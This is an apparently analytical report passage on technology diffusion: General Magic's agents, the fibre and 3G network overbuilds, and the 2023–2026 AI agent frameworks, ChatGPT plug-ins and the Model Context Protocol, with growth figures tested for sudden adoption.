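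General Magic's income is a poor measure of how much people used its product. In early 1995 most of it came from one-time licence fees, according to its first-quarter results (1995). Partners paid these fees whether or not anybody used the product, so the company could report revenue of $4.2 million for a quarter in which its agents did little besides handle mail.

### How the web took over

In *Speaking With General Magic's Jim White* (Pen-Based Computing, 1995), White recalled that General Magic had not originally thought of using the internet, because businesses hardly noticed it in 1990. He and his colleagues could imagine building a public network only by working with companies that already ran such networks, so they started with AT&T and then approached telephone companies in Japan and France.

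This choice undercut the commercial advantage that White saw in agents. Outside developers were supposed to add services freely, but only telephone companies could find out how to program an agent until October 31, 1995, when General Magic put the documentation and programming tools on its website. By then, anyone could publish a web page without a telephone company's permission, and anyone with a browser could read it.

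AT&T was also shifting from private networks to the internet, and it closed PersonaLink as part of that shift, according to its announcement (1996). On the same day, General Magic (1996) announced that subscribers would get internet e-mail and a web browser for their devices. The handheld devices could therefore stay in use after the network AT&T had built for them closed.

General Magic also tried to bring Telescript to the web. If a website installed the software that ran agents, an agent could wait there and report when a page changed. Another tool let agents fetch pages from sites without that software, but an agent could not understand what it fetched. White gave the example of a page containing the words "War and Peace", which an agent would not recognise as a book title. He said an agent had no way to check whether a hundred websites sold a product below a given price.

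The warehouse in White's code avoided this difficulty because its catalogue had labelled entries for each product and price. PersonaLink could have required every shop to provide such labels, but it had hardly any shops. The web offered more and more to read and buy, but its pages were written for people rather than software agents.

Meanwhile Sun Microsystems' Java, another language for moving programs between computers, was spreading with the web. Java programs travelled in the opposite direction from General Magic's agents, from a website to the user's browser, where they could animate a page. They could not carry out tasks while the user's computer was off, but users could see their effects immediately, and Netscape and Microsoft had decided to include Java in their products. White thought Java "beautifully positioned" for the web.

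### Too early, or the wrong kind of network?

*Sony Magic Link* attributes the failure to the technology of the 1990s. Owners complained about sluggish software, a slow modem and a screen that was hard to read. IEEE Spectrum, drawing on a documentary about General Magic, describes a company too absorbed in its own vision to notice the web. If the technology was to blame, General Magic built early infrastructure, which becomes useful as soon as the missing parts arrive. If the company's inattention was to blame, it built wrongly specified infrastructure, which does not fit those parts and has to be rebuilt or replaced.

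The device failed largely because it was too early. Later handheld computers and smartphones widely copied Magic Cap's on-screen keyboard, according to IEEE Spectrum. Several employees went on to build successful products. Tony Fadell helped create the iPod and the iPhone, and Kevin Lynch became lead engineer of the Apple Watch. In the mid-2000s, designers moved away from pictures of desks and other real objects like those in Magic Cap, partly because devices had gained so many features that they needed a plainer screen.

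It is harder to argue that Telescript and PersonaLink failed because they were early. The things they lacked included faster connections, cheaper devices and large numbers of people and shops online. All of these arrived, but the mobile networks and online services that later spread did not use either one. There is also weak evidence that price was not the only obstacle. In December 1995 General Magic began giving away a trial version of Magic Cap for Windows, which let people reach PersonaLink from a computer they already owned, according to sippey's *Magic Tricks*, an online column. AT&T announced PersonaLink's closure seven months later. The evidence is weak because the program was unfinished and AT&T was already losing interest.

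The first device also shipped two years behind the company's own schedule, according to *General Magic*, a business school case study (Coates and Rachleff, 2007). A launch in 1992 would have meant even weaker hardware, but it would have given PersonaLink two years to attract shops before the public discovered the web.

The strongest point in Telescript's defence is that its agents could travel over the internet as well as private networks, as White notes in his paper. But every computer an agent visited needed special software to run it, and website owners had little reason to install that software while so few people had agents to send. A browser could open any site without such preparation. Choosing AT&T's network over the internet was therefore only part of the problem. General Magic also assumed that a few large operators would equip their computers for agents and that shops would follow,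 whereas the web grew because people could join it one site at a time.

Even on the internet, though, an agent that compared prices would have been too early, because no program of the time could make sense of an ordinary shop's page. White predicted that people would come to use the web through automated agents, with or without Telescript. Thirty years later, language models such as OpenAI's o3 could search the web and read pages written for people, without special software on the sites. The use General Magic had planned for became possible without the company's infrastructure.

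In the model of the 600 uses, an integration counted as finished once the tools were in place. General Magic's tools were in place in 1994, but hardly anyone offered the services they connected to, so the tools did nothing to speed up online shopping when it came.

The mistake was hard to see in advance. In *General Magic Unveils Magic Cap OS* (January 1994), Slater judged Telescript "all but assured a pervasive role" because nobody else offered a way for programs on different kinds of devices to communicate. Halfhill and Reinhardt were more cautious in *Just Like Magic?* (1994) and expected the infrastructure to take years to build. They listed systems from Sun, Microsoft and the Open Software Foundation (an industry group) as Telescript's closest rivals, and did not mention the web.

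## Fibre and 3G networks built before their main uses

AT&T's network for General Magic's agents closed before it was much used. Around the same time, telephone companies made two much larger bets on future demand, and in both cases the demand eventually came. From about 1996 to 2001, they laid far more long-distance optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and much of it lay idle for years. In 2000, European companies paid enormous sums for licences to run 3G, the third generation of mobile networks. The 3G networks also had few users at first, but by 2009 some were so crowded that customers struggled to connect.

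### Building for traffic that did not come

Most of the cost of laying fibre is in planning the route, getting permission and digging. Adding more strands to an open trench costs very little, so a company that expects to need them later has good reason to install them at the same time. It can leave the spare strands "dark", with no equipment sending light through them, until customers appear.

How much fibre companies needed to lay depended on how fast internet traffic would grow, and many people in the industry believed that it doubled about every three months. *Internet traffic growth*, a set of slides by Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, gives examples. The chairman of LINX, a London internet exchange, said traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 the head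 of Level 3, a company that sold fibre capacity, told financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not keep up with such growth.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows only eightfold. A company that built for the faster rate but saw the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed with simple arithmetic that the popular figure could not have held for long. At the end of 1994, the backbones, or main long-distance links, in the United States carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of doubling every three months would have multiplied this almost 17 million times. Even if 500 million people had shared that traffic, each would have received 1.5 megabits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that ran at 28 kilobits a second at most, and they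 were online for less than an hour a day.

Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, made better estimates from the records they could find. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put traffic growth at about 100% a year, and Odlyzko found much the same rate up to 2000. Traffic had also doubled each year in the early 1990s. The exception was 1995 and 1996, when it did double every three or four months and grew about a hundredfold over the two years.

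That burst was sudden by the test this report applies. Monthly growth rose from about 6% to an average of 21% and stayed high for up to two years. The burst coincided with the arrival of the web, which Odlyzko considers a notable exception to the usual slow spread of new technology online. It began before most of the extra fibre was in the ground, so that fibre cannot have caused it. After the burst ended, companies kept building as if it were continuing. They had little data to show otherwise, because internet providers would not release their traffic figures. According to CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, reliable data took five years to emerge.

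Some people disputed Odlyzko's estimates. According to Caslon, an online guide to networks, the internet pioneer Larry Roberts thought traffic had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year until January 2000, 3.6 during 2000, and 4 by the first half of 2001. Vint Cerf, another pioneer, doubted that it ever grew by 300% a year. Even if Roberts was right, monthly growth rose only from about 9% to 12%, well short of the doubling the test requires.

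### What happened when capacity arrived

SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had an expensive link to the United States that was badly congested in late 1998. In December 1998 it tripled the link's capacity. Odlyzko found only a brief and modest spurt in traffic, whereas a large jump would be expected if the shortage had been holding back a lot of use. Two further capacity increases in 2000 also had no large effect.

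Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic from the United States on this link grew by 88% a year, or about 5% a month, while capacity grew by 165% a year. At those rates, traffic rose about 20-fold over the period and capacity about 100-fold, so the link was about a fifth as full at the end as at the beginning.

Odlyzko thought some of this spare capacity was useful. People buy fast computers that sit idle more than 99% of the time because they want a quick response when they use them. Similarly, a half-empty network link gives better service than a full one. But this justifies only a margin above demand, and builders who expected traffic to double every 100 days had built far more than that.

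### The missing connection to the home

Video could have used much of the spare fibre, but the connections into people's homes were too slow, and lighting more fibre between cities would not have sped them up. Odlyzko estimated that reasonably good video needed 1.5 megabits a second. A two-hour film at that rate is about 1.35 gigabytes, which would have taken 107 hours to download over a 28-kilobit modem.

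Home connections were therefore the last missing part. The long-distance network was ready for all homes at once, but each home needed its own connection, so they improved one household at a time. Ofcom (2010), the UK communications regulator, reports that 37% of residential internet connections were broadband at the end of 2004 and 95% at the end of 2009. The number of fixed broadband lines, including those of small businesses, rose from 6.1 million to 18.2 million over the same period. Annual growth was highest in 2005, at 62%, and slowed every year to about 5% in 2009.

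Netflix built its business by renting out DVDs by post before internet connections were good enough for streaming. When it began streaming in 2007, it already had many subscribers paying monthly for films, so it only had to persuade them to receive them in a different way. General Magic, by contrast, had a network and a device but very few customers.

YouTube, which opened in 2005, had no such base, but its videos were short and free. By 2008 it was streaming about 31 petabytes (31,000 terabytes) a month, according to a Cisco estimate in Engadget's *AT&T tells FCC just how important T-Mobile is, in 381-page redacted document* (2011). That was about as much data as all the internet backbones in the United States had carried in December 2000, at the height of the fibre boom (an estimated 20 to 35 petabytes).

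Yet total traffic did not grow faster. Odlyzko estimated growth of 50% to 60% a year in the late 2000s, which was slower than before. CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* objects that Odlyzko used only public data, while traffic was increasingly moving to private links. A rival estimate that covered some of those links was 50% to 100% a year. Even the top of that range equals the growth rate of the late 1990s. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long, continuing decline in the growth rate.

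A service as large as YouTube could appear without raising the growth rate of traffic because other traffic had grown too. If US traffic had risen by only 50% a year after 2000, it would have reached 500 to 900 petabytes a month by the end of 2008, and YouTube's worldwide traffic would have equalled only 3% to 6% of that. Use of the fibre does not meet the test for sudden diffusion in the years when video arrived, though streaming may well have spread suddenly among particular groups of viewers.

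### Who paid for the fibre

Demand came too late for many of the companies that had built the network. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed. KPNQwest, which Dutch and American telephone companies had founded in 1999 to build a 13,000-kilometre network across Europe, collapsed in 2002. Some of these companies had made large deals to buy capacity from each other, so part of the demand they saw came from other operators. Their shareholders and lenders bore much of the losses.

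Later owners of the fibre could use it without having to earn back the full cost of laying it. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002 and came back in 2003 as AboveNet. It made a profit of $72 million in 2011, and another company bought it for $2.2 billion in 2012. Customers gained too, because the price of long-distance capacity fell quickly, and Netflix and YouTube could send video across a continent without first paying to lay fibre.

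### Licences for an unknown use

The British auction of 3G licences ended on April 27, 2000 and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of the country's gross national product, according to Binmore and Klemperer's *The Biggest Auction Ever*. The British and German auctions together raised about $80 billion. Klemperer (2002) puts the price at over 600 euros per inhabitant in both countries, compared with 240 in Italy, 170 in the Netherlands, 100 in Austria and 20 in Switzerland.

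These prices are not reliable forecasts of how much people would use 3G, since a British company paid much more than a Swiss one for roughly the same opportunity. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) argues that the licences were worth similar amounts everywhere and that the low prices came mainly from badly designed auctions, which made it easy for companies to collude and gave newcomers little reason to bid. Investors had also become more doubtful about 3G during 2000.

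3G networks took time to build, and customers took longer to join them. The first network opened in 2001, and most others followed from 2003 (Brydon, 2009, *3G networks will evolve, but will they cope?*). At the end of 2004, more than four years after the British auction, only about one in 25 UK mobile connections used 3G. The number of 3G connections then rose quickly but never suddenly, from 2.6 million to 25.5 million in five years. Ofcom describes this growth as accelerating because operators added 7.1 million connections in 2009, up from 5.9 million in 2008. In percentage terms, though, growth slowed every year, from 77% in 2005 to 39% in 2009.

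Before smartphones, people with an internet-capable phone mostly used the internet through WAP, the Wireless Application Protocol, which displayed simplified pages on a small screen. Website owners had to prepare these pages separately, and had little reason to while few people visited. Brydon lists WAP, text messages and game downloads among the services that put hardly any load on a network. A minute of WAP browsing used about 0.065 megabytes, a minute of ordinary web browsing 0.2, and a minute of high-quality video 3.66.

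Most people in Britain had a phone that could go online long before they wanted to use it for that. By mid-2010 about 91% of handsets could reach the internet, yet in a November 2009 survey, half of the people with feature phones, the simpler kind, said they never used them to go online. Besides a network and a suitable phone, these users needed something worth doing on a small screen, at a price they would pay.

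### The iPhone and AT&T's traffic

Apple began selling the iPhone on June 29, 2007, and AT&T was the phone's only network in the United States. Its browser could display ordinary web pages, so website owners did not have to prepare anything for it. In July 2008 Apple released a second model, the iPhone 3G, and opened the App Store, which let people install programs written by other companies.

AT&T later published several conflicting figures for the growth of its mobile data traffic. Computerwoche's *AT&T mobile data growth eases* reports a rise from just over 1 billion megabytes in the third quarter of 2007 to 30.3 billion in the same quarter of 2010, a 30-fold increase, or about 10% a month. But Engadget's *AT&T filing shows that smartphone data is facing huge growth* (2011) gives 8,000% between 2007 and 2010, an 81-fold increase. AT&T had a reason to choose the larger figure, because it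 was asking regulators to let it buy T-Mobile's US business and arguing that its own network was running out of capacity.

Both figures end at about 10 petabytes a month, so they must start from different levels. The larger one implies only about 0.12 petabytes a month at some point in 2007, roughly a third of the third-quarter level, so it probably counts from near the start of the year. If so, AT&T's traffic almost tripled by the third quarter, and the iPhone was on sale for only the last part of that rise.

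After that, growth slowed. In October 2009 AT&T reported that traffic had grown nearly 5,000% in three years, according to InternetNews' *AT&T Faces 5,000 Percent Surge in Traffic*, which works out at between 11% and 12% a month. Traffic doubled between 2010 and 2011, according to Donovan (2012), *Wireless Data Volume on AT&T's Network Continues to Double Annually*, which is about 6% a month. None of these figures gives the growth rate before the iPhone, so they cannot show whether its launch suddenly changed that rate.

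A chart in Rysavy Research's *HSPA to LTE-Advanced* (2009) shows 3G data traffic across many operators rising about 18-fold between January 2007 and May 2009, while voice calls only doubled. When AT&T's technology chief, John Donovan, said that the iPhone was not the only device behind the growth, Elmer-DeWitt's column *AT&T* (2009) marked the release dates of the two iPhones on the chart and argued that the curve bent upward at each.

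The first of those bends is a coincidence, because the original iPhone could not use 3G. It relied on EDGE, an older and slower data service, so it could not have added to traffic on the networks in the chart, though it could have increased AT&T's total, which included EDGE. A link between the iPhone 3G and the second bend is more plausible, because that phone did use these networks, but the chart combines operators in many countries, and some of them did not sell it.

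### Better figures from Hong Kong

Hong Kong's telephone regulator, OFTA, counted mobile data across all the territory's networks, which makes the growth rate much easier to follow. Its *Growth of mobile data usage exemplifies HK's development as wireless city* (2009) reports 147 terabytes for January 2009, four times the total a year earlier and 14 times that of January 2007. A Legislative Council paper gives the totals for July 2009 and July 2010, and *Communications, the Media and Information Technology*, an overview of the territory's industry, gives 1,847 terabytes for December 2010. The monthly growth rates between these dates are as follows.

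| Period | Growth in mobile data | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to January 2008 | 3.5-fold | 11% |
| January 2008 to January 2009 | 4-fold | 12% |
| January to July 2009 | 2.6-fold | 17% |
| July 2009 to July 2010 | 3.2-fold | 10% |
| July to December 2010 | 1.5-fold | 8% |

Before the iPhone 3G and the App Store existed, use was already growing by 11% a month. Growth was fastest in a half-year soon after they launched, but the rate was only about one and a half times that of 2008 and soon fell back, so Hong Kong fails the test. Extrapolating the growth of 2007 would have given an estimate for late 2010 only about a quarter below the actual traffic.

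World mobile data traffic grew about as steadily. It nearly tripled in each of the three years to 2010, according to Cisco figures in *Cisco Records Explosion in Mobile Broadband Data Traffic During 2010* (MarkJ, 2011). In 2010 it grew 2.6-fold, equivalent to about 8% a month.

T-Mobile's network in the Netherlands is the best candidate for a sudden jump. According to Brydon, it carried 2.5 terabytes a week at the start of 2008, 3.1 in the middle of the year and 20.5 by December. Monthly growth rose from under 4% in the first half of the year to 37% in the second. The iPhone 3G and the App Store both arrived at the start of the second half, and T-Mobile said that iPhone users surfed the web 30 to 40 times as much as its other data customers. The network passes the test if growth stayed above about 7% a month afterwards, but the figures end in December. The figures also show how a jump at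 one company can be hidden in the total for a whole market, where other companies get the phone later or not at all.

An earlier break in the trend may have happened before the Hong Kong figures begin. In Finland, where Apple did not yet sell the iPhone, mobile data grew nearly 11-fold during 2007, or about 22% a month, according to Light Reading's *Internet Tidal Wave Hits 3G*. Without figures for 2006, it is impossible to tell whether this burst of growth began in 2007 or earlier.

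### The phone, the apps and the price

AT&T told regulators that a smartphone generated 24 times the traffic of an ordinary phone. If none of its customers had a smartphone at first and half of them then bought one, total traffic would rise 12.5-fold. If every customer switched, it would rise 24-fold, still less than the 30-fold increase AT&T recorded. So the company must also have gained customers or other kinds of device, or people must have used each phone more over time. The figure of 24 dates from when smartphones already had apps and faster connections, so it includes the effects of those as well as of the phones themselves.

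The effect of apps is harder to separate from that of the iPhone 3G, because the App Store opened at almost the same time as the phone went on sale. People had downloaded a billion apps by April 2009. But apps did not start the growth in mobile data, which had been nearly as fast in Hong Kong before there were any apps, and AT&T's growth slowed as the number of apps increased. These figures don't rule out that apps kept growth going for longer than the phone alone could have.

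In Britain, much of the growth in mobile data came from laptops. Ofcom estimated that volumes rose by over 2,200% in the two years to the end of 2009, as quoted in Broadband Traffic Management's *Ofcom* (2010). Its revenue and cost figures imply that volumes grew seven- or eightfold in 2008 and about threefold in 2009. The number of smartphone users rose by only 39% in 2008, but mobile companies were promoting "dongles" that year, small modems that connect a laptop to a 3G network. Mobile Broadband Info (2008) reports that monthly sales rose from 69,000 to 133,000 between February and June. A typical dongle user used 0.5 to 1 gigabyte a month, as much as 8 to 17 people who each browsed the web on a phone for ten minutes a day.

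A dongle needed no new apps or special web pages, because its owner already had a computer and knew what to do with it. Owners had lacked a fast enough connection at a reasonable price. The 3G networks of 2003 typically delivered 200 to 300 kilobits a second. An upgrade called HSPA raised this to between 1 and 4 megabits, and by the end of 2007 most operators had installed the part that speeds up downloads. The network people came to use was therefore slightly different from the one companies had built early, although the upgrade was cheap compared with building a new network.

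Operators with empty networks also had a strong reason to cut prices. They offered flat monthly rates, and Ofcom calculates that the cost per unit of data in Britain fell by 92% in two years. This overstates the price cut, because a customer on a flat rate who uses ten times as much data sees the cost per unit fall by 90% while paying the same amount. Still, Light Reading lists pricing among the reasons traffic in 2007 grew fourfold in some markets and eightfold in others. Cheap data explains the early growth better than the iPhone does, because it came before the iPhone and was available in places where nobody could buy the phone.

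Price may also explain the one break in the British figures for smartphones. The number of users grew by 2% to 4% a month from late 2007 to mid-2009, through the arrival of the iPhone and the App Store. Monthly growth then rose from about 2% in the spring of 2009 to nearly 7% by the end of the year. It was still about 6% in early 2010, although it may have slowed by May, when the figures end. If the faster growth lasted, this was a sudden jump. Over the same year, two-year contracts, which let customers pay for an expensive phone in smaller instalments, rose from less than a third to about 80% of new contracts that included a phone. But more models had also come onto the market, and the popularity of costly phones may itself have led companies to offer longer contracts.

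Traffic growth in Britain was slowing during those same months, because new phone owners used much less data than the previous year's laptop users. Traffic is also a doubtful measure of diffusion. Someone who switches from ten minutes of WAP a day to ten minutes of video uses 56 times as much data. The number of British people going online by phone rose about 2.4-fold in the two years to early 2010, or less than 4% a month, while data volumes rose more than 20-fold over nearly the same period.

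### Congestion without a sudden jump

The spare capacity did not last long. A network that is one-tenth full can carry ten times its current traffic. If traffic grows by 10% a month, the network fills in two years, and at 6% a month, the rate on the internet backbones, it fills in a little over three. Steady growth at the rate AT&T reported is therefore enough to explain its troubles, without a sudden jump.

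In crowded places such as Manhattan at lunchtime, AT&T's network could stop working completely. "3G networks were not designed effectively for this kind of usage," Donovan told Fortune (2009). A mast serves only the people near it, so a network with plenty of spare capacity on average can still fail on one street. Dongle users in Britain had similar complaints, and the share who rated their ability to stay connected as poor rose from 9% in June 2008 to 20% in July 2009. AT&T spent $21.1 billion upgrading its wireless network between 2008 and 2010, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T filing provides interesting industry data*.

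Unlike the builders of fibre, mobile companies already had millions of customers who paid for calls, so they could survive years of weak demand for data. Some of them profited when that demand grew. Data rose from 18.4% of AT&T's wireless service revenue in the third quarter of 2007 to 29.4% two years later, according to Converge Digest, and the average customer's bill also rose. In Britain, mobile companies' retail revenue fell by 3.5% in 2009, the first fall on record, even though their networks carried about three times as much data. The British government had collected its £22.5 billion in licence fees before the networks existed. Apple and its app developers reached customers through those networks without having paid for licences or masts.

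## Agent frameworks and plug-ins of 2023 and 2024

The fibre and 3G networks could carry data from the day they opened, but they had few customers for years. The agent tools of 2023, by contrast, drew interest from tens of thousands of people within days, but they were of little practical use because the models inside them made too many mistakes.

LangChain was a library of ready-made parts for connecting a language model to documents and other programs. AutoGPT and BabyAGI put a model in a loop and left it to pursue a goal. OpenAI's plug-ins let ChatGPT use other companies' services, such as OpenTable's restaurant bookings. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which offered all AI products a common way to connect to outside tools.

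### How the loop works

An agent framework writes the model's prompts and turns its answers into actions. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, call this software scaffolding. Suppose a user wants an agent to reserve a book at a particular library branch. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. The user states the goal. The framework puts it into a prompt, along with a list of tools the model may use, such as a web browser.
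2. The model writes a plan: find the catalogue, search for the book, choose the branch, place the reservation.
3. The model writes a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format, such as a search for the title. The framework recognises the format and runs the search.
4. The framework copies the result, perhaps a list of ten editions, into the next prompt.
5. The model reads the result and chooses the next step. The loop then returns to step 3, until the model reports that it has finished or the user stops it.

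The models of 2023 often failed at step 3. *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Rickard, 2023) reported that GPT-4 picked the wrong tools or could not reliably make several calls in a row. The models also failed at step 5. AutoGPT was known for endlessly repeating the same subtask, which developers blamed on its poor memory of what it had already done. Every result takes up room in the prompt, and models then could read only a limited amount of text at once.

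Toner and colleagues gave an agent the library errand at a workshop in May 2024, and it got both the book and the branch wrong. In one earlier test it had chosen the right book but the wrong branch, and in another it had succeeded completely. The loop gives an agent little chance to notice such a mistake. A library's website confirms a reservation for the wrong book just as it would for the right one, so the result that goes into the next prompt looks like success. A mistake in a computer program is often easier to catch, because the program stops with an error message that the model can read.

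Three attempts by one agent are weak evidence, but they fit the workshop's broader conclusion that agents were "not particularly useful" in 2024 and unlikely to spread without further advances. Those advances had come by 2025, when GPT-5 could reliably finish some of METR's tasks that take an expert more than an hour. In August 2026, ChatGPT began finding restaurant tables through OpenTable and two other services, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The user still selects the table to book, which guards against the kind of mistake the library agent made.

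### AutoGPT's stars

AutoGPT appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, at the end of March 2023. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. By April 12, AutoGPT had over 33,000 stars, or about 2,500 a day, according to Know Your Meme. Significant Gravitas, the company behind the program, called it experimental on its *Auto-GPT* page and warned that the newest version "may often be in a broken state".

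Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* lists 187,900 stars on November 1, 2026, which made the project the 40th most starred on GitHub. Few of those stars are recent. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows a gain of 826 in the 61 days to late November, or about 14 a day. The developers are still working on the project and accepted 1,412 sets of changes to the code in the same period.

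Giving a project a star on GitHub takes one click, and people rarely remove the star if they never run the program. The 2023 surge in stars therefore measures curiosity, which the test for sudden diffusion excludes. Toner and colleagues write that the early agents usually got stuck before they reached their goal, so probably few people used AutoGPT for regular work.

The attention did have one lasting effect. In 2023, Christiano worried that hardly anyone was investing in agents. By the middle of 2024, startups such as Adept, MultiOn and Lindy had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build them, and Google had previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes for a user. Toner and colleagues credit AutoGPT and BabyAGI with showing that the gap between writing text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed.

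### ChatGPT's plug-ins

OpenAI announced plug-ins on March 23, 2023, with 12 partners, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier. To offer a plug-in, a company needed an API, the interface through which other programs use its service, and many companies already had one. The company then wrote one file describing the API in OpenAPI, an existing standard format, and another giving the plug-in's name and purpose. When a user switched on the plug-in, ChatGPT added this information to the prompt so that the model could call the service. OpenAI built two plug-ins itself, a web browser and a "code interpreter" that ran Python programs the model wrote.

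OpenAI began giving all Plus subscribers access to plug-ins on May 12. Less than four weeks later, Rickard reported that Sam Altman did not think plug-ins, apart from the browser, had product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI asked for the interview in which Altman said this to be taken down. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any plug-in from another company.

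Unreliable models were one likely cause. Rickard suggested another, that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. A better model would not remove this cause. Browsing and the code interpreter improved ChatGPT's answers to questions people were already asking it, so they did not compete with websites in this way.

Users could not start new conversations with plug-ins after March 19, 2024, and existing ones ended on April 9, according to a forum notice titled *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI counted a little more than 1,000 plug-ins in the store, although Gizmodo reported thousands. OpenAI said people preferred GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT it had introduced in November 2023, and that its new store already had hundreds of thousands of them. Comparing the two counts exaggerates the difference in demand, because anyone with a paid subscription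 could make a GPT by writing instructions, whereas a plug-in required an API.

OpenAI is now phasing out GPTs too. Since October 26, 2026, many corporate customers have been unable to create new ones, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains how to convert old ones into plug-ins, a name the company revived in July 2026. The new plug-ins can combine written instructions with connections to outside services through MCP. ChatGPT selects an installed plug-in when it seems relevant, whereas users in 2023 had to select plug-ins at the start of a conversation.

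Zapier, which links business programs to one another, was able to keep its links to those programs while the formats for AI kept changing. It closed its ChatGPT plug-in on OpenAI's schedule and has also stopped developing AI Actions, another product for connecting AI to its service. It now offers an MCP connection to more than 9,000 programs.

### A connector for every product

When OpenAI announced plug-ins, it expected open standards to emerge for connecting AI to other software. The standard that succeeded, MCP, came from a competitor, Anthropic. According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), David Soria Parra proposed it to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic published it on November 25.

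To connect a service, a developer writes a program called an MCP server, which lists the tools the service offers and describes how to call them. Any AI product that supports MCP can then use those tools. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that by December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public servers, and that products supporting MCP included ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Linking each of these five products separately to 10,000 services would take 50,000 integrations. With a shared format, it takes 10,000 servers and one addition to each product.

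In the earlier example of 600 uses, a shared connector made all the waiting uses available the day it shipped. MCP was slower because somebody still had to write a server for each service and arrange permission to use it. Developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, according to the July 2026 release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. Anthropic's directory for Claude grew from just over 75 connectors in December 2025 to more than 950 by late July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Even with this rapid growth, the backlog took many months to clear.

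Developers also had to rebuild part of the protocol, which was successful but had been designed before anyone knew how heavily people would use it. In the original design, a server sometimes had to remember a user's earlier requests, so a company with many servers had to send each user back to the same one or give all the servers access to the same records. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, writes that this made large deployments complicated to build and run. Since the July 2026 version, each request has carried everything needed to answer it, so any available server can respond. That version also began to phase out three older features.

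### How fast MCP spread

The project measures adoption by downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the packages programmers use to build with MCP. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put monthly downloads at near zero at launch, over 90 million in November 2025, and over 700 million in November 2026. Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic extends MCP protocol to link AI agents to production systems* (2026) reports 300 million in April 2026. Growth therefore averaged about 27% a month from November to April and 13% a month after that.

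These rates do not suggest a sudden jump in the second year. The kits had about 5 billion downloads by November 2026, more than 4.5 billion of which came in the previous 12 months. That leaves at most about 500 million for the first year, which ended with a month of 90 million. If growth in that year was steady, it was roughly 20% a month or more, so 27% was less than twice the earlier rate. A short jump within the first year is still possible. The figures also do not all cover the same programming languages.

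Downloads are also a poor count of users, because automated systems fetch the same package again each time they rebuild a program. Tool calls measure use more directly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times the January level, an average increase of 92% a month. Over about the same period, monthly SDK downloads grew only about fourfold.

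This is the strongest candidate for sudden diffusion among the early agent tools. Calls more than doubled in August, but that was hardly faster than the average for the preceding months, so any break in the trend came earlier in the year or before it. This case would pass the test if calls had been growing by less than about 46% a month until then. The foundation gives no figure from before January, but the January level was probably low because OpenAI had opened its directory to outside developers' apps only on December 17 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A single request can also produce several calls, so calls can rise without more users if a model checks more sources.

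One company in the foundation's article did count people. Railway, which runs software for other developers, had more than six times as many daily MCP users in August as in July. If they kept using it, that was a sudden jump at one company. But the foundation promotes MCP and presumably chose striking examples. It also credits the new version of the protocol with helping companies handle the extra traffic, but OpenAI had launched its new plug-in directory and an agent called ChatGPT Work in the same month, so it is hard to say which change was the last missing part.

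Independent evidence supports the claim that MCP is widely used, but doesn't show how quickly it spread. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) drew on input from more than 40 developers and found adoption "widespread and diverse". The developers used MCP for debugging, for working with old systems, and for giving colleagues who don't program access to data. Much of this use is inside companies, so outsiders can't count the servers. At Anthropic, the most popular internal servers connect to the company's knowledge base and to Slack, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

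### Who controls the protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) project, the fund's board decides how to spend money and which members and projects to admit, but does not set the protocol's technical direction.

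The Model Context Protocol's governance rules give two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, the final say on technical questions. They appoint the core maintainers and can veto their decisions. There are currently six core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Membership belongs to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The rules also require at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed, which protects companies that have already built on it.

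Neutral ownership gives Anthropic's competitors less reason to create a rival format. But it does not explain MCP's early growth, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it before the handover.

### What lasted from the early tools

Habryka's prediction that models would learn to plan for themselves largely came true with models such as o3. Models also learned to write correct tool calls. By July 2024 OpenAI was advertising how well GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did at "function calling", its name for step 3 of the loop.

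Even so, some of the more elaborate ideas have come back. AutoGPT could create extra copies of the model and give each one a specialised task. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro so that several agents could work on different parts of a task in parallel. A month earlier it had introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the programs it needs and decides what it may do on its own. This is close to what AutoGPT was meant to do in 2023, but now the company that makes the model also supplies the agent.

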